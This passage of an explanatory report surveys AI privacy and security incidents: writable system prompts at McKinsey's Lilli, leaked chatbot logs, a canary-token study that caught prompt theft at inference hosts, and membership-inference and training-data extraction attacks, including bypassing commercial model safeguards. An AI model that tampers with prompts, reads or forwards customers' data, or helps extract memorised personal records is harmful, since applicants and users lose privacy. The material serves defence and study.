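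Changing a prompt also takes less work than changing records. An attacker would have to find and edit each stored score in the housing office's database, whereas one edit to the prompt affects future applicants as well.

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The independent commentary rightly calls this too absolute. A database can record every change to a table, with the time and the account responsible, if the organisation has set it up to do so. The commentary adds that controls on prompts are still immature in many organisations.

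Tampering with standing instructions has happened elsewhere. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes software that persistently rewrote a coding agent's trusted instructions to make the agent advertise another company's service. Staff can also make such changes, as happened at the AI company xAI.

### An ordinary flaw or an unguarded asset

Security specialists interpret the Lilli case in two ways. Some see an ordinary software failure that happened to reach an AI system. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, by D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, makes this case most clearly. D'Angelo points out that nobody had to trick the model. Public documentation, missing login requirements, an injection flaw and missing permission checks would have exposed any web application, and security teams have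 known how to prevent all four for years.

On the other reading, McKinsey had failed to protect a new kind of asset, its assistant's prompts. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), from the Accountable AI Lab at the Wharton business school, argues that the volume of leaked messages distracts from an equally serious problem, which is that the prompts were writable. It compares rewriting them to a supply-chain attack on a company's reasoning, because the change affects every decision that relies on the assistant.

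The two readings are largely compatible, since the first concerns how the agent got in and the second what it could have done next. D'Angelo accepts that the AI layer widened the possible damage. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, calls the flaws "classic" failures of application security, but also says that traditional frameworks have no category for the risk of silently altered answers. That last claim seems too strong, because engineers have long controlled who may change a system's settings, and a system prompt is a setting written in ordinary language. However, a few sentences in a system prompt may change more than earlier kinds of settings could, and the effects may be harder to test for.

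The disagreement affects where an organisation spends its money. On the ordinary reading, McKinsey needed only to close the endpoints and repair the database code. But an organisation with thousands of endpoints will probably miss one again. The stronger argument for treating prompts as assets in their own right is that they should be protected however the next intruder gets in.

The Lilli case supports Smith and Ingram's view that ordinary intrusions are often more practical than attacks on the model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft report, also supports this view. It describes real attackers who exploited exposed AI gateways, the programs that route requests to models. The attackers harvested credentials and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which requires understanding how a model works.

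CodeWall later reported a similar success at Bain, another consulting firm, where its agent got a foothold in 18 minutes (*How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*). CodeWall said it could view nearly 10,000 conversations with the platform's chatbot, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. These cases cannot show how common such flaws are, because CodeWall sells security testing, picks its own targets and has little reason to publicise failures.

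### Protecting system prompts

D'Angelo objects to keeping prompts as ordinary editable rows in an application's database. Wharton recommends version history, integrity checks, access controls, audit trails and a way to undo unauthorised changes.

Storing the prompts separately would have mattered most in Lilli's case. If the web application can read the prompts but not write to them, an attacker cannot use an injection flaw in the search function to change them. Version history keeps every earlier text, with the date and the person who approved it. This lets the operator restore the old prompt and work out which answers the altered one affected, though it does not prevent the change itself.

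An integrity check can stop the system from using an altered prompt. It uses a hash function *h*, which turns a text into a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. When the operator approves a prompt *p₀*, it saves the code *h(p₀)*. Before using a prompt *p*, the system computes *h(p)* and runs only if *h(p) = h(p₀)*. The operator has to save the code where an attacker cannot change it, because an attacker who can change both the prompt and the code can pass the check.

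None of these measures would have protected the chat messages, which needed logins, permission checks and shorter retention. The measures are easier to apply to a few dozen prompts than to the 3.68 million passages in the retrieval store, which also shape answers and need constant updating. They also do little against an insider authorised to approve new prompts.

The housing office could also use version history as evidence if an applicant suspected tampering. Wharton suggests that after any breach, organisations should ask whether the system's behaviour changed and whether they need to recheck past outputs. In a benefits office, rechecking would mean reopening decisions about people who may not know anything went wrong.

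### Stored conversations at Sears and 302.ai

AI systems can expose personal data without a break-in. *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, by the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler (2026), describes three unencrypted databases that anyone could open without a password. They held about 3.7 million chat transcripts, call recordings and call transcripts from 2024 to 2026. All the files Fowler sampled referred to Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair business, and many referred to its AI assistant, "Samantha". The files contained customers' names, addresses, email addresses and repair appointments.

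More than 1.4 million of the files were audio recordings of calls with their transcripts. When some customers failed to hang up, the system kept recording for up to four hours, capturing conversations unrelated to appliances. Fowler notified Sears's parent company, and the databases were closed to the public the next day. He could not determine how long they had been open, whether Sears or a contractor ran them, or whether anyone else had found them.

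The second exposure was at 302.ai, a supplier that gives its customers access to models from several AI companies. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible cloud storage, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses, and over 26,000 archives of conversation data. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence of malicious access. In the same year, however, intruders stole stored prompts from AI hosting companies.

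The logs included customer-support chats from a sex doll manufacturer. Customers who wrote to the company's chatbot may never have heard of 302.ai, and had no practical way to check how it stored their conversations.

An account record contains only the fields the organisation chose, such as a name, an address and an order number, while a chat log contains whatever the person typed, often including the reason for the request and details about other people. The sex doll company's order list would already be embarrassing, but its support chats could also show what a customer wanted, what went wrong and how they felt about it. After another exposure, involving a popular chat app, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations* found that users had asked about suicide and illegal drugs.

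Voice recordings can reveal more than typed messages. A listener can often guess a speaker's age, accent or distress, and the Sears recordings may include relatives or visitors who never contacted the company. Fowler calls voice data a biometric fingerprint and warns that criminals can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio. Under the GDPR, however, a recording becomes biometric data only when it is technically processed in a way that can identify the speaker. It is personal data either way, and customers whose recordings leak cannot change their voices as they would a password.

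These logs can also help attackers. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler shows a log that revealed some of the Sears chatbot's logic and warns that chatbot systems can expose their prompts too. Someone who knows when an assistant refuses a request or passes it to a human has a better chance of manipulating the assistant.

If European law applied to these exposures, the people affected would have a stronger case than the man at the German electronics shop, because outsiders did see some of the data. Fowler listened to calls, and Cybernews's researchers examined chat logs. But they were unlikely to misuse what they found, so a court would probably want some reason to think that others had also accessed the data. At Sears, as Fowler says, only an internal forensic audit could establish whether anyone else had.

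## Stolen prompts at AI hosting companies in 2026

At Sears and 302.ai, anyone could open stored conversations. Prompts can also leak on their way to the model, because many businesses that build AI into their products rely on other companies to run the models. In November 2026 the American security company Dragos published evidence that intruders, resellers and an AI lab's automated systems had been reading customers' prompts, including some that customers had asked companies not to store.

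### The path of a prompt

Suppose the housing office's software company stops running the model on rented servers and instead pays per request to use a hosted one. When a caseworker opens an application, the company's program combines the system prompt, the application and any letters from the retrieval store into one long text. It sends this text to a router, a service such as OpenRouter that gives customers one connection to many models. The router picks a hosting company, or inference provider. Some hosts run the model on their own machines, while others resell another company's service and pass the text on again. The answer returns by the same route.

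Encryption protects the text only between these stops. As iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) explains, each stop decrypts the prompt into plain text to determine where to send it next. Every company on the route can therefore read the whole prompt and answer. In the housing office's case, that would include the new address of the woman who left a violent partner.

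The customer's main protection is a promise called zero data retention. Under this promise, a company does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. OpenRouter's customers can restrict a request to endpoints (each one host's entry point for one model) with zero-retention status. They can also exclude hosts that may store data, but the default setting allows them. Opting out of training does not necessarily prevent storage, because a host may still keep customers' text for other reasons.

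Even when a host honours zero retention, an intruder on the server can copy the text while the model works on it, because the host has to hold it in memory. Customers also have no ordinary way to check whether a host is keeping copies. Dragos set out to test this from the outside.

### Bait in two million prompts

HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether a system can be broken into, led the study. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the team planted bait in about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials. The credentials included keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS),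 Amazon's cloud business.

Security engineers call this kind of bait a canary token. According to iMagazine, each secret went into only one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would record any attempt to use it. If somebody logged in with a key, the team could look up which prompt had contained it, when they had sent it, and to which company. They could not always tell who had leaked the key, because the company might have passed the prompt on without telling anyone.

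### Intruders inside three hosting companies

The team found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting duty does not help customers until the company notices the breach.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach in detail. During a few short windows in late October, the attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one host. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The host had rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived.

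The thief tested some keys within hours, then listed the storage folders in the accounts, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. This produced tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the hosts, because secrets from both were used on one rented server. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing whether systems can be broken into, but only to confirm that the stolen keys still worked.

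In the two smaller breaches, the attackers took some requests that Dragos had marked for zero retention. Either the hosts had stored these requests despite promising not to, or the attackers copied them as they passed through. Moore's comment fits the second possibility: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

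The hosting company Together AI is probably one of the three companies that Dragos did not name. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the company's disclosure of 21 November. Together had collected samples of customers' prompts to three models, mainly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private repository for software testing. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then published a credential that gave access to the repository. Together's automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed it, but somebody had already used the credential to download the samples.

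That person searched the samples for passwords and keys to other services and tried them. Five of those credentials were Dragos's bait, which gives the study some support from a company with no reason to exaggerate. Together says it has no reason to believe the intruder shared the data and understands that the samples have since been deleted. It was still reviewing whether the samples contained sensitive personal information.

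Zero retention would have helped in Together's case, because the company would have had no stored prompts to lose. Together has now made it the default for new accounts. The setting would have made no difference at the host where the attacker copied requests as they arrived.

Several other hosts disclosed intrusions that month. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an attacker took over a Phala server that was running without its full security protections. The attacker could read requests to one model from 21 October to 8 November. That period overlaps with the largest breach in the study, but this does not show that they were the same event.

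NEAR AI sells a stronger technical protection called confidential computing, in which the model runs inside a sealed part of the hardware. This protects data even from the operator and the host machine, but not from a flaw in the program running inside. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models, and gained control of software inside the sealed area. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on the affected server, including confidential ones, as the model processed them.

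The same intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 AI agents, which were running on an older system without the seal. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations from its Private Chat service.

*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second security incident at Fireworks AI exposed customer data and some conversations with Notion AI. Notion AI is the assistant in Notion, an app for notes and shared documents.

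### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Dragos found that some people read prompts without having to break in. One online marketplace sends each request to the seller offering the model at the lowest price. Some sellers listed models cheaply, turned on request logging and read the requests they received. Hosts ordinarily use logging to find faults. Dragos did not name the marketplace or say that it belongs to OpenRouter.

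These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into Dragos's test servers, trying to log in with full administrator rights. Someone also used the same machine to test several AWS keys. According to Cornelißen, Dragos says part of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. That would give thieves a reason to collect more keys, and the attacker in the largest breach had tried to unlock models at Amazon's hosting service.

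Customers could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. One of the keys had gone to a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling anyone. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. When the researchers traced about 2,000 routes, they found several hundred systems they could not identify.

They also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of words) to every prompt. The Hacker News does not report what the added text contains or whether it changes the answers. This practice shows that a company on the route can alter a prompt as well as read it. A dishonest host could add a sentence telling the model to give low scores to certain housing applicants, or change the scores on the way back. The office's own copy of the system prompt would be intact, so the version history and integrity checks that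 would have helped McKinsey would not detect the change. Nobody has reported this kind of manipulation at any of the hosts.

### Links opened by an AI lab

A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. These markings evidently did not protect the requests, although the higher share may only reflect how they were routed.

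Dragos's study did not name the lab. OpenRouter and later Moore identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent.

The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American hosts that resell MiniMax's models. iMagazine points out that customers who had chosen an American host to keep their data in the United States were sending it to China. One reseller, Novita, said that a routing error had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service.

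MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It admitted that the affected requests included zero-retention requests. The company has since deleted the saved links and switched the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. It says it recorded only links and internet addresses, and that the requests it checked showed no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

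This explanation plausibly accounts for most of the opened links, since companies do scan links for malicious software. But a system that opens a link days after the request must have stored that part of the prompt, which is incompatible with zero retention. Scanning for security can also still expose personal data. Many services share documents through links that work for anyone who has them, so a scanner that opened a link to an applicant's medical certificate would also download the certificate.

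Security scanning explains two other events less well. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app made by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a security log containing complete links would explain it equally well. Staff might have shared the odd link while investigating it. In either case, people were sharing part of a prompt that was supposed to be private.

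The other event was a series of attempts to copy private software repositories mentioned in the prompts. The attempts came from a different cloud service and involved only prompts to this lab's models. According to The News International, they followed the end of the link-opening on 22 October, and MiniMax did not comment on them or on the Feishu chat.

Like MiniMax's systems, those of one large American provider kept returning to a secret link. They were still visiting it more than two months after Dragos had sent a single request to the provider's search service.

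### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. Dragos had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. An endpoint must pass new checks to regain the status. OpenRouter also notified all potentially affected customers, began adapting Dragos's method to keep testing hosts, and started checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

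By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three hosts it removed. Cornelißen notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three hosts that attackers had broken into. A customer of a removed host therefore cannot tell from the public record whether OpenRouter removed it because attackers got in or because the host failed to keep a promise.

### What the bait can show

Different kinds of bait support different conclusions, as the table shows.

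| What happened to the bait | What it shows | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used an AWS key and tried to create new users | Someone extracted the key from the prompt and wanted lasting access | None that seems plausible |
| Somebody typed a password into a test server by hand | A person had read the prompt | None that seems plausible |
| A system opened a link days later | Some system had kept at least the link | A security scanner or web crawler |
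| A program tried to copy a private code repository | Some system had kept the address and was looking for the code | A crawler that follows every address it finds |

The number of keys that thieves use, *U*, is a lower bound on the number of stolen prompts. If thieves try a share *p* of the keys they steal, they have copied roughly *U / p* bait prompts, which is at least *U* because *p* cannot be more than 1. For example, thieves who try one key in ten and use 200 have copied about 2,000 prompts.

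In the largest breach, *p* was probably close to 1, because Dragos could tell that the attacker had copied all of its requests. But the 200 keys cover only Dragos's own prompts. If, hypothetically, Dragos had sent one in every 5,000 requests that the host received during those windows, and the attacker had copied them all, the total would be a million. A small number of triggered baits can therefore indicate a very large theft.

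Unused bait is harder to interpret. If a thief copies *n* bait prompts and tries the key in each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that no key is used is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. If *p* is one in ten, the chance is about 35% for ten copied baits and about 0.5% for fifty. If many baits stay unused for a long time, that is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody is copying everything in search of keys.

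The study provides much less evidence about other kinds of thief. It was designed to catch people who wanted credentials or opened links, so it would have missed someone who only read housing applications. A blackmailer looking for diagnoses has no use for an AWS key, so *p* is zero and the bait stays unused however many prompts the blackmailer copies. An attacker who copies traffic for only a few minutes could also miss the bait.

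### Shorter routes

Most of the advice after the study concerned credentials. Atlas Cloud, another company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of its models as exposed. It advised them to check their prompts for keys, passwords and private links and revoke any that had leaked. Revoking credentials does little to help an applicant whose diagnosis or family history was in the prompt.

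Some governments tell staff not to put any personal data into outside AI services. Taiwan's guidelines of October 2023 prohibit government staff from giving such data to generative AI, but allow closed models on an agency's own premises under certain conditions. Hong Kong's guide of July 2026 has a similar rule for external and public AI platforms. The housing office could not follow such a rule without changing its present system, because nearly all of each prompt is personal data.

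The office could instead send its requests through fewer companies. Dragos recommends that customers pick their hosts themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the router and any reseller, though that company can still suffer a breach. The office could also run a model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Files about evictions, illness and domestic violence seem to qualify, but the office would need staff who can secure the machine.

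### Whom to complain to

The usual distinction between outsiders, insiders and suppliers does not fit these cases well. The attacker in the largest breach was an outsider who gained a supplier's access. The seller in France was a supplier who had legitimate access to the requests but was unknown to customers. Together's coding agent was a program with an insider's access, and it made a mistake that a careless insider might make.

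Contracts and security checks apply to companies that the customer can name. The housing office can examine its software company and ask which router it uses, but it cannot examine a seller who won a single request by offering the lowest price, or a lab that received the text through someone else's routing error.

An applicant has even less information. Under the GDPR, she can complain to the housing office, which remains responsible for her data and may owe her compensation. But she needs a reason to suspect that the stolen prompts included her application, and the warnings went to business customers. A warning will reach her only if the host or router tells the software company, the software company tells the office, and someone works out whose details the prompts contained.

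Zero retention makes that last step harder, because a host that kept its promise has no copy of the prompts and cannot tell anyone what an intruder took. Dragos knew exactly which of its prompts had leaked only because it had kept its own list. The housing office would need a similar record of what it sent, when, and by which route, and would have to protect that record as another store of sensitive data.

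Chinese law would probably not help her either. Article 11 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibits providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing records that identify a user, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Even there, Article 11 protects the user of the service, who in the housing office's case is the caseworker or the software company, not the applicant described in the prompt.

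## Experiments that recover personal data from trained models

The intruders at the AI hosting companies copied prompts passing through a server. Personal data can also leak from a trained model without a break-in, because some of its training text may be recoverable from its weights. The text used to train the housing office's model includes the 40,000 closed case files.

### Why models memorise

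A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text *x* made up of the tokens *x₁, x₂, …, xₙ*, the loss is

*ℓ(x) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]*

A model can usually lower its loss, the measure of its prediction error, by learning general patterns. A model that has read many eviction notices can predict most of the wording of the next one. But no general pattern predicts a particular tenant's phone number, so the loss on those digits falls only if the model memorises them, meaning its weights retain the digits.

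Models memorise a passage more readily when it is repeated in the training data, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. Larger models also memorise more, because they have more room for detail. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both review earlier experiments that found these two effects. The second review adds that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text.

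Case files repeat personal data even after duplicate files are deleted, because thirty different letters to the same applicant contain the same name and address thirty times.

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues correctly. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a paper about models that generate artificial patient records, applies the standard definition to medical data. Under this definition, a string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a passage *p* of *k* tokens followed by *s*, and the model produces *s* when given *p* and set to output the most probable token at each step. In a patient's record, *p* could be the history up to last year and *s* the next diagnosis.

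A smaller *k* means the attacker needs to know less beforehand. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) points out that the definition misses imperfect copies. A model that gets one word of a sentence wrong may still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

A correct continuation can be a lucky guess. To rule this out, researchers plant random sequences in the training data and check whether the model reproduces them. A model can't guess a random sequence from general knowledge, so if it reproduces one, it must have memorised it.

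### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The tenant-screening firm from the earlier example might write a plausible summary of a man's circumstances and test whether the housing office's model responds to it as it does to text from its training data.

A low loss alone is poor evidence, because ordinary text has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. The strongest attacks therefore train reference models of their own, some with the record *x* in their training data and some without it. They then compare how likely the target model's loss would be in each group:

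*Λ(x) = p(ℓ(x) | trained with x) / p(ℓ(x) | trained without x)*

Suppose the reference models trained without the man's record have losses around 3.0 on it, and those trained with it have losses around 2.6. If the office's model has a loss of 2.62, *Λ* is well above 1 and the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Training so many models is expensive, so for years nobody knew whether the method worked on language models of realistic size. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models on web text, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (individual weights). They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member of the training data higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing has an AUC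 of 0.5 and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

With 128 reference models, the attack did better than guessing on models trained in the typical way, on each text once. Its best score was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, and the attack scored only 0.553 against the largest model.

The attack worked better when a model had trained on the same data more than once. When the team halved the training data and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. In another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This matters for the housing office because companies that adapt a model to a small collection of files often train on it several times.

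Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation. Hayes and colleagues explain that many of these studies used texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and newer texts as non-members. The attacks could then succeed by recognising newer text, without detecting membership. In fairer tests, they often did barely better than guessing.

### How base rates change the result

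Even a good attack can produce mostly false accusations if few of the people it tests were in the training data. Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of members (the true positive rate, *TPR*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members (the false positive rate, *FPR*). If *π* is the share of candidates who really were members, the probability that a flagged person was one is

*π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)*

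For a screening firm that tests 100,000 people, the results would be as follows.

| Share who were in the training data | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |

Laboratory experiments usually resemble the bottom row. In one of the attacks by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts ranked as most likely to be members were members, but half of all the candidates were members. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, about 2.5% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been members.

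An attacker who has already narrowed the list can draw a much stronger conclusion from a flag. A landlord who knows that a tenant lived in the city and lost his job in the right year may start from even odds that the tenant claimed housing benefit, and a flag is then close to proof. A weak attack can still harm people, including those it flags wrongly. If a screening firm rejected all 149 people flagged in the top row, the 99 who never claimed housing benefit would lose the flat along with the 50 who did.

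### Inferring a person's attributes

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to an unknown fact about a person. The attacker knows some of the person's details *x* and the output *y*, tries each possible value *v* of the missing detail, and picks the one that makes

*P(v) · P(y | x, v)*

largest. *P(v)* is how common the value is in the population. *P(y | x, v)* is how well the value explains the output.

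Suppose a landlord knows an applicant's income, rent and age, and has seen his priority score of 71. The landlord submits two invented applications with the same income, rent and age, but mentions a disability in only one. That application scores 71 and the other scores 58. Unless disability is very rare among such applicants, the landlord can conclude that the applicant probably has a disability.

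In an early experiment, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) attacked a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Using the model and some demographic information about a patient, they could predict the patient's genetic markers. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model with only a person's name and the model's confidence scores.

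The two experiments raise somewhat different privacy concerns. A recognisable face must come largely from that person's photographs in the training data. The warfarin model reflects a general medical relationship between genes and doses, so it may allow the same inference about a patient who was never in the training data. The landlord's trick also works on this year's applicants, whose files were not used to train the model. Removing a person's record from the training data would not protect them from that kind of inference, but limiting who can see scores and submit test applications would help.

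### Extracting memorised text

Extraction is the most direct of the three attacks because the model itself produces the private text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was possible with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The researchers generated 600,000 samples, selected 1,800 using signs such as unusually low loss, and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text. Of those 604, 78 (13%) contained personal names or contact details: 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 gave contact details, some of them for businesses.

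The experiment also showed that GPT-2 was more likely to reproduce text that was repeated in its training data. One training document listed the same web links many times, and the largest version of the model could reproduce links that appeared 33 times or more. Smaller versions needed more repetitions.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a helpful assistant, and ordinary questions rarely produced memorised text. The team found an unusual kind of request that made it stop behaving like an assistant and output training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised personal details. OpenAI had not published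 its training data, so the team confirmed the passages by matching them against several terabytes of public web text.

ChatGPT no longer runs on that model, but later safeguards have had gaps too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows the share of the first Harry Potter novel that they recovered almost word for word in each model's best run.

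| Model | Share recovered | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These were the best cases, and most attempts across the study's eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also a poor stand-in for a case file, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. The experiment therefore shows that safeguards on commercial models can fail to block memorised text, but not that those models have memorised much about private individuals.

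*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tests whether 10,000 real emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron can be extracted from the open Pythia models, which were trained on them. As a control, it runs the same test on 2,000 emails that were probably not in the training data. If a model seemed to reproduce those as well, the test would be counting good guesses as memorisation.

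The housing office's main risk comes from fine-tuning, the further training of the model on the office's own files. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models that learned a task from sensitive text such as health records. The personal details appeared only in the inputs, and the models never had to produce them. The same is true of the office's model, which reads names and diagnoses in the files but has to produce only a score and a short reason. The paper tests whether such a model will complete a personal detail when given the exact words that preceded it in training. Because more elaborate attacks exist, the paper treats the success rate of this test as roughly a minimum.

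That test assumes the attacker already has part of the file. A stranger would rarely have it, but a former partner with an old letter from the office might. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* criticises earlier medical studies for making this assumption and counting only exact copies. It also measures whether a model discloses a sensitive diagnosis in different words, and separates text that reveals something about a patient from standard phrases found in thousands of notes. The distinction also matters in a housing office, where a model can reproduce a memorised standard paragraph on appeals without harming anyone.

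A record can be hard to extract from a model even when an attack can easily detect that it was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data. The easiest had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being extracted on each attempt, so a 90% chance of extracting it at least once would take about 230,000 attempts. An operator that tests only for extraction could therefore miss the risk that an attacker learns whose records were in the training data.

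### Differential privacy

Filters and refusals make a model less likely to print what it has memorised, but they are useless once someone has the weights. Differential privacy limits what the weights can retain about any single record in the first place. It requires that a model trained with a record be hard to distinguish from one trained without it. Formally, let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ by one record. For every set of possible results *S*,

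*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ*

A smaller *ε* means stronger protection, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". The left side is then the attack's true positive rate and the probability on the right is its false positive rate, so

*TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ*

This limit holds for every membership attack, including those not yet invented. With *ε* = 1 and ignoring *δ*, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 0.27% of members. With *ε* = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and therefore sets no limit.

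The guarantee also helps people suspected of being in the training data by making that suspicion less reliable. With *ε* = 1, if 1% of candidates were in the training data, an accusation has at most about a 2.7% chance of being right, compared with 34% for the attack in the earlier example.

The usual defence limits how much any single record can influence the model. At each training step, the program computes how each record would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise also hides rare patterns that the model ought to learn.

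Training with differential privacy makes models less accurate. De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy with *ε* = 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard image test on which ordinary models exceed 95% (*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, 2022). In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with *ε* of at most 2, and said models trained this way were roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

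The loss of accuracy can hurt people. Fredrikson and colleagues found that privacy settings strong enough to stop their warfarin attack would have exposed patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. In the housing office, the noise would probably affect unusual applications most, because the model has few similar files to learn from. A family with a rare medical need might get a worse score.

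The protection also depends on what counts as a "record". If one person appears in three files and the guarantee covers one file at a time, the effective *ε* for that person triples. With *ε* = 1 per file, the upper limit on the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 2%. The office would do better to treat everything about one household as a single record.

Real attacks often achieve much less than the worst case the formula describes. A setting of *ε* = 8 may still reduce memorisation considerably, though the office could not use the formula to prove it.

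### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The GDPR, including its duties on security and breach reporting, applies to the weights only if they contain personal data. If they do, a former applicant could ask the office to erase her data from the model, which might mean retraining it. Otherwise, she has rights over her case file and the model's answers, but not over the model.

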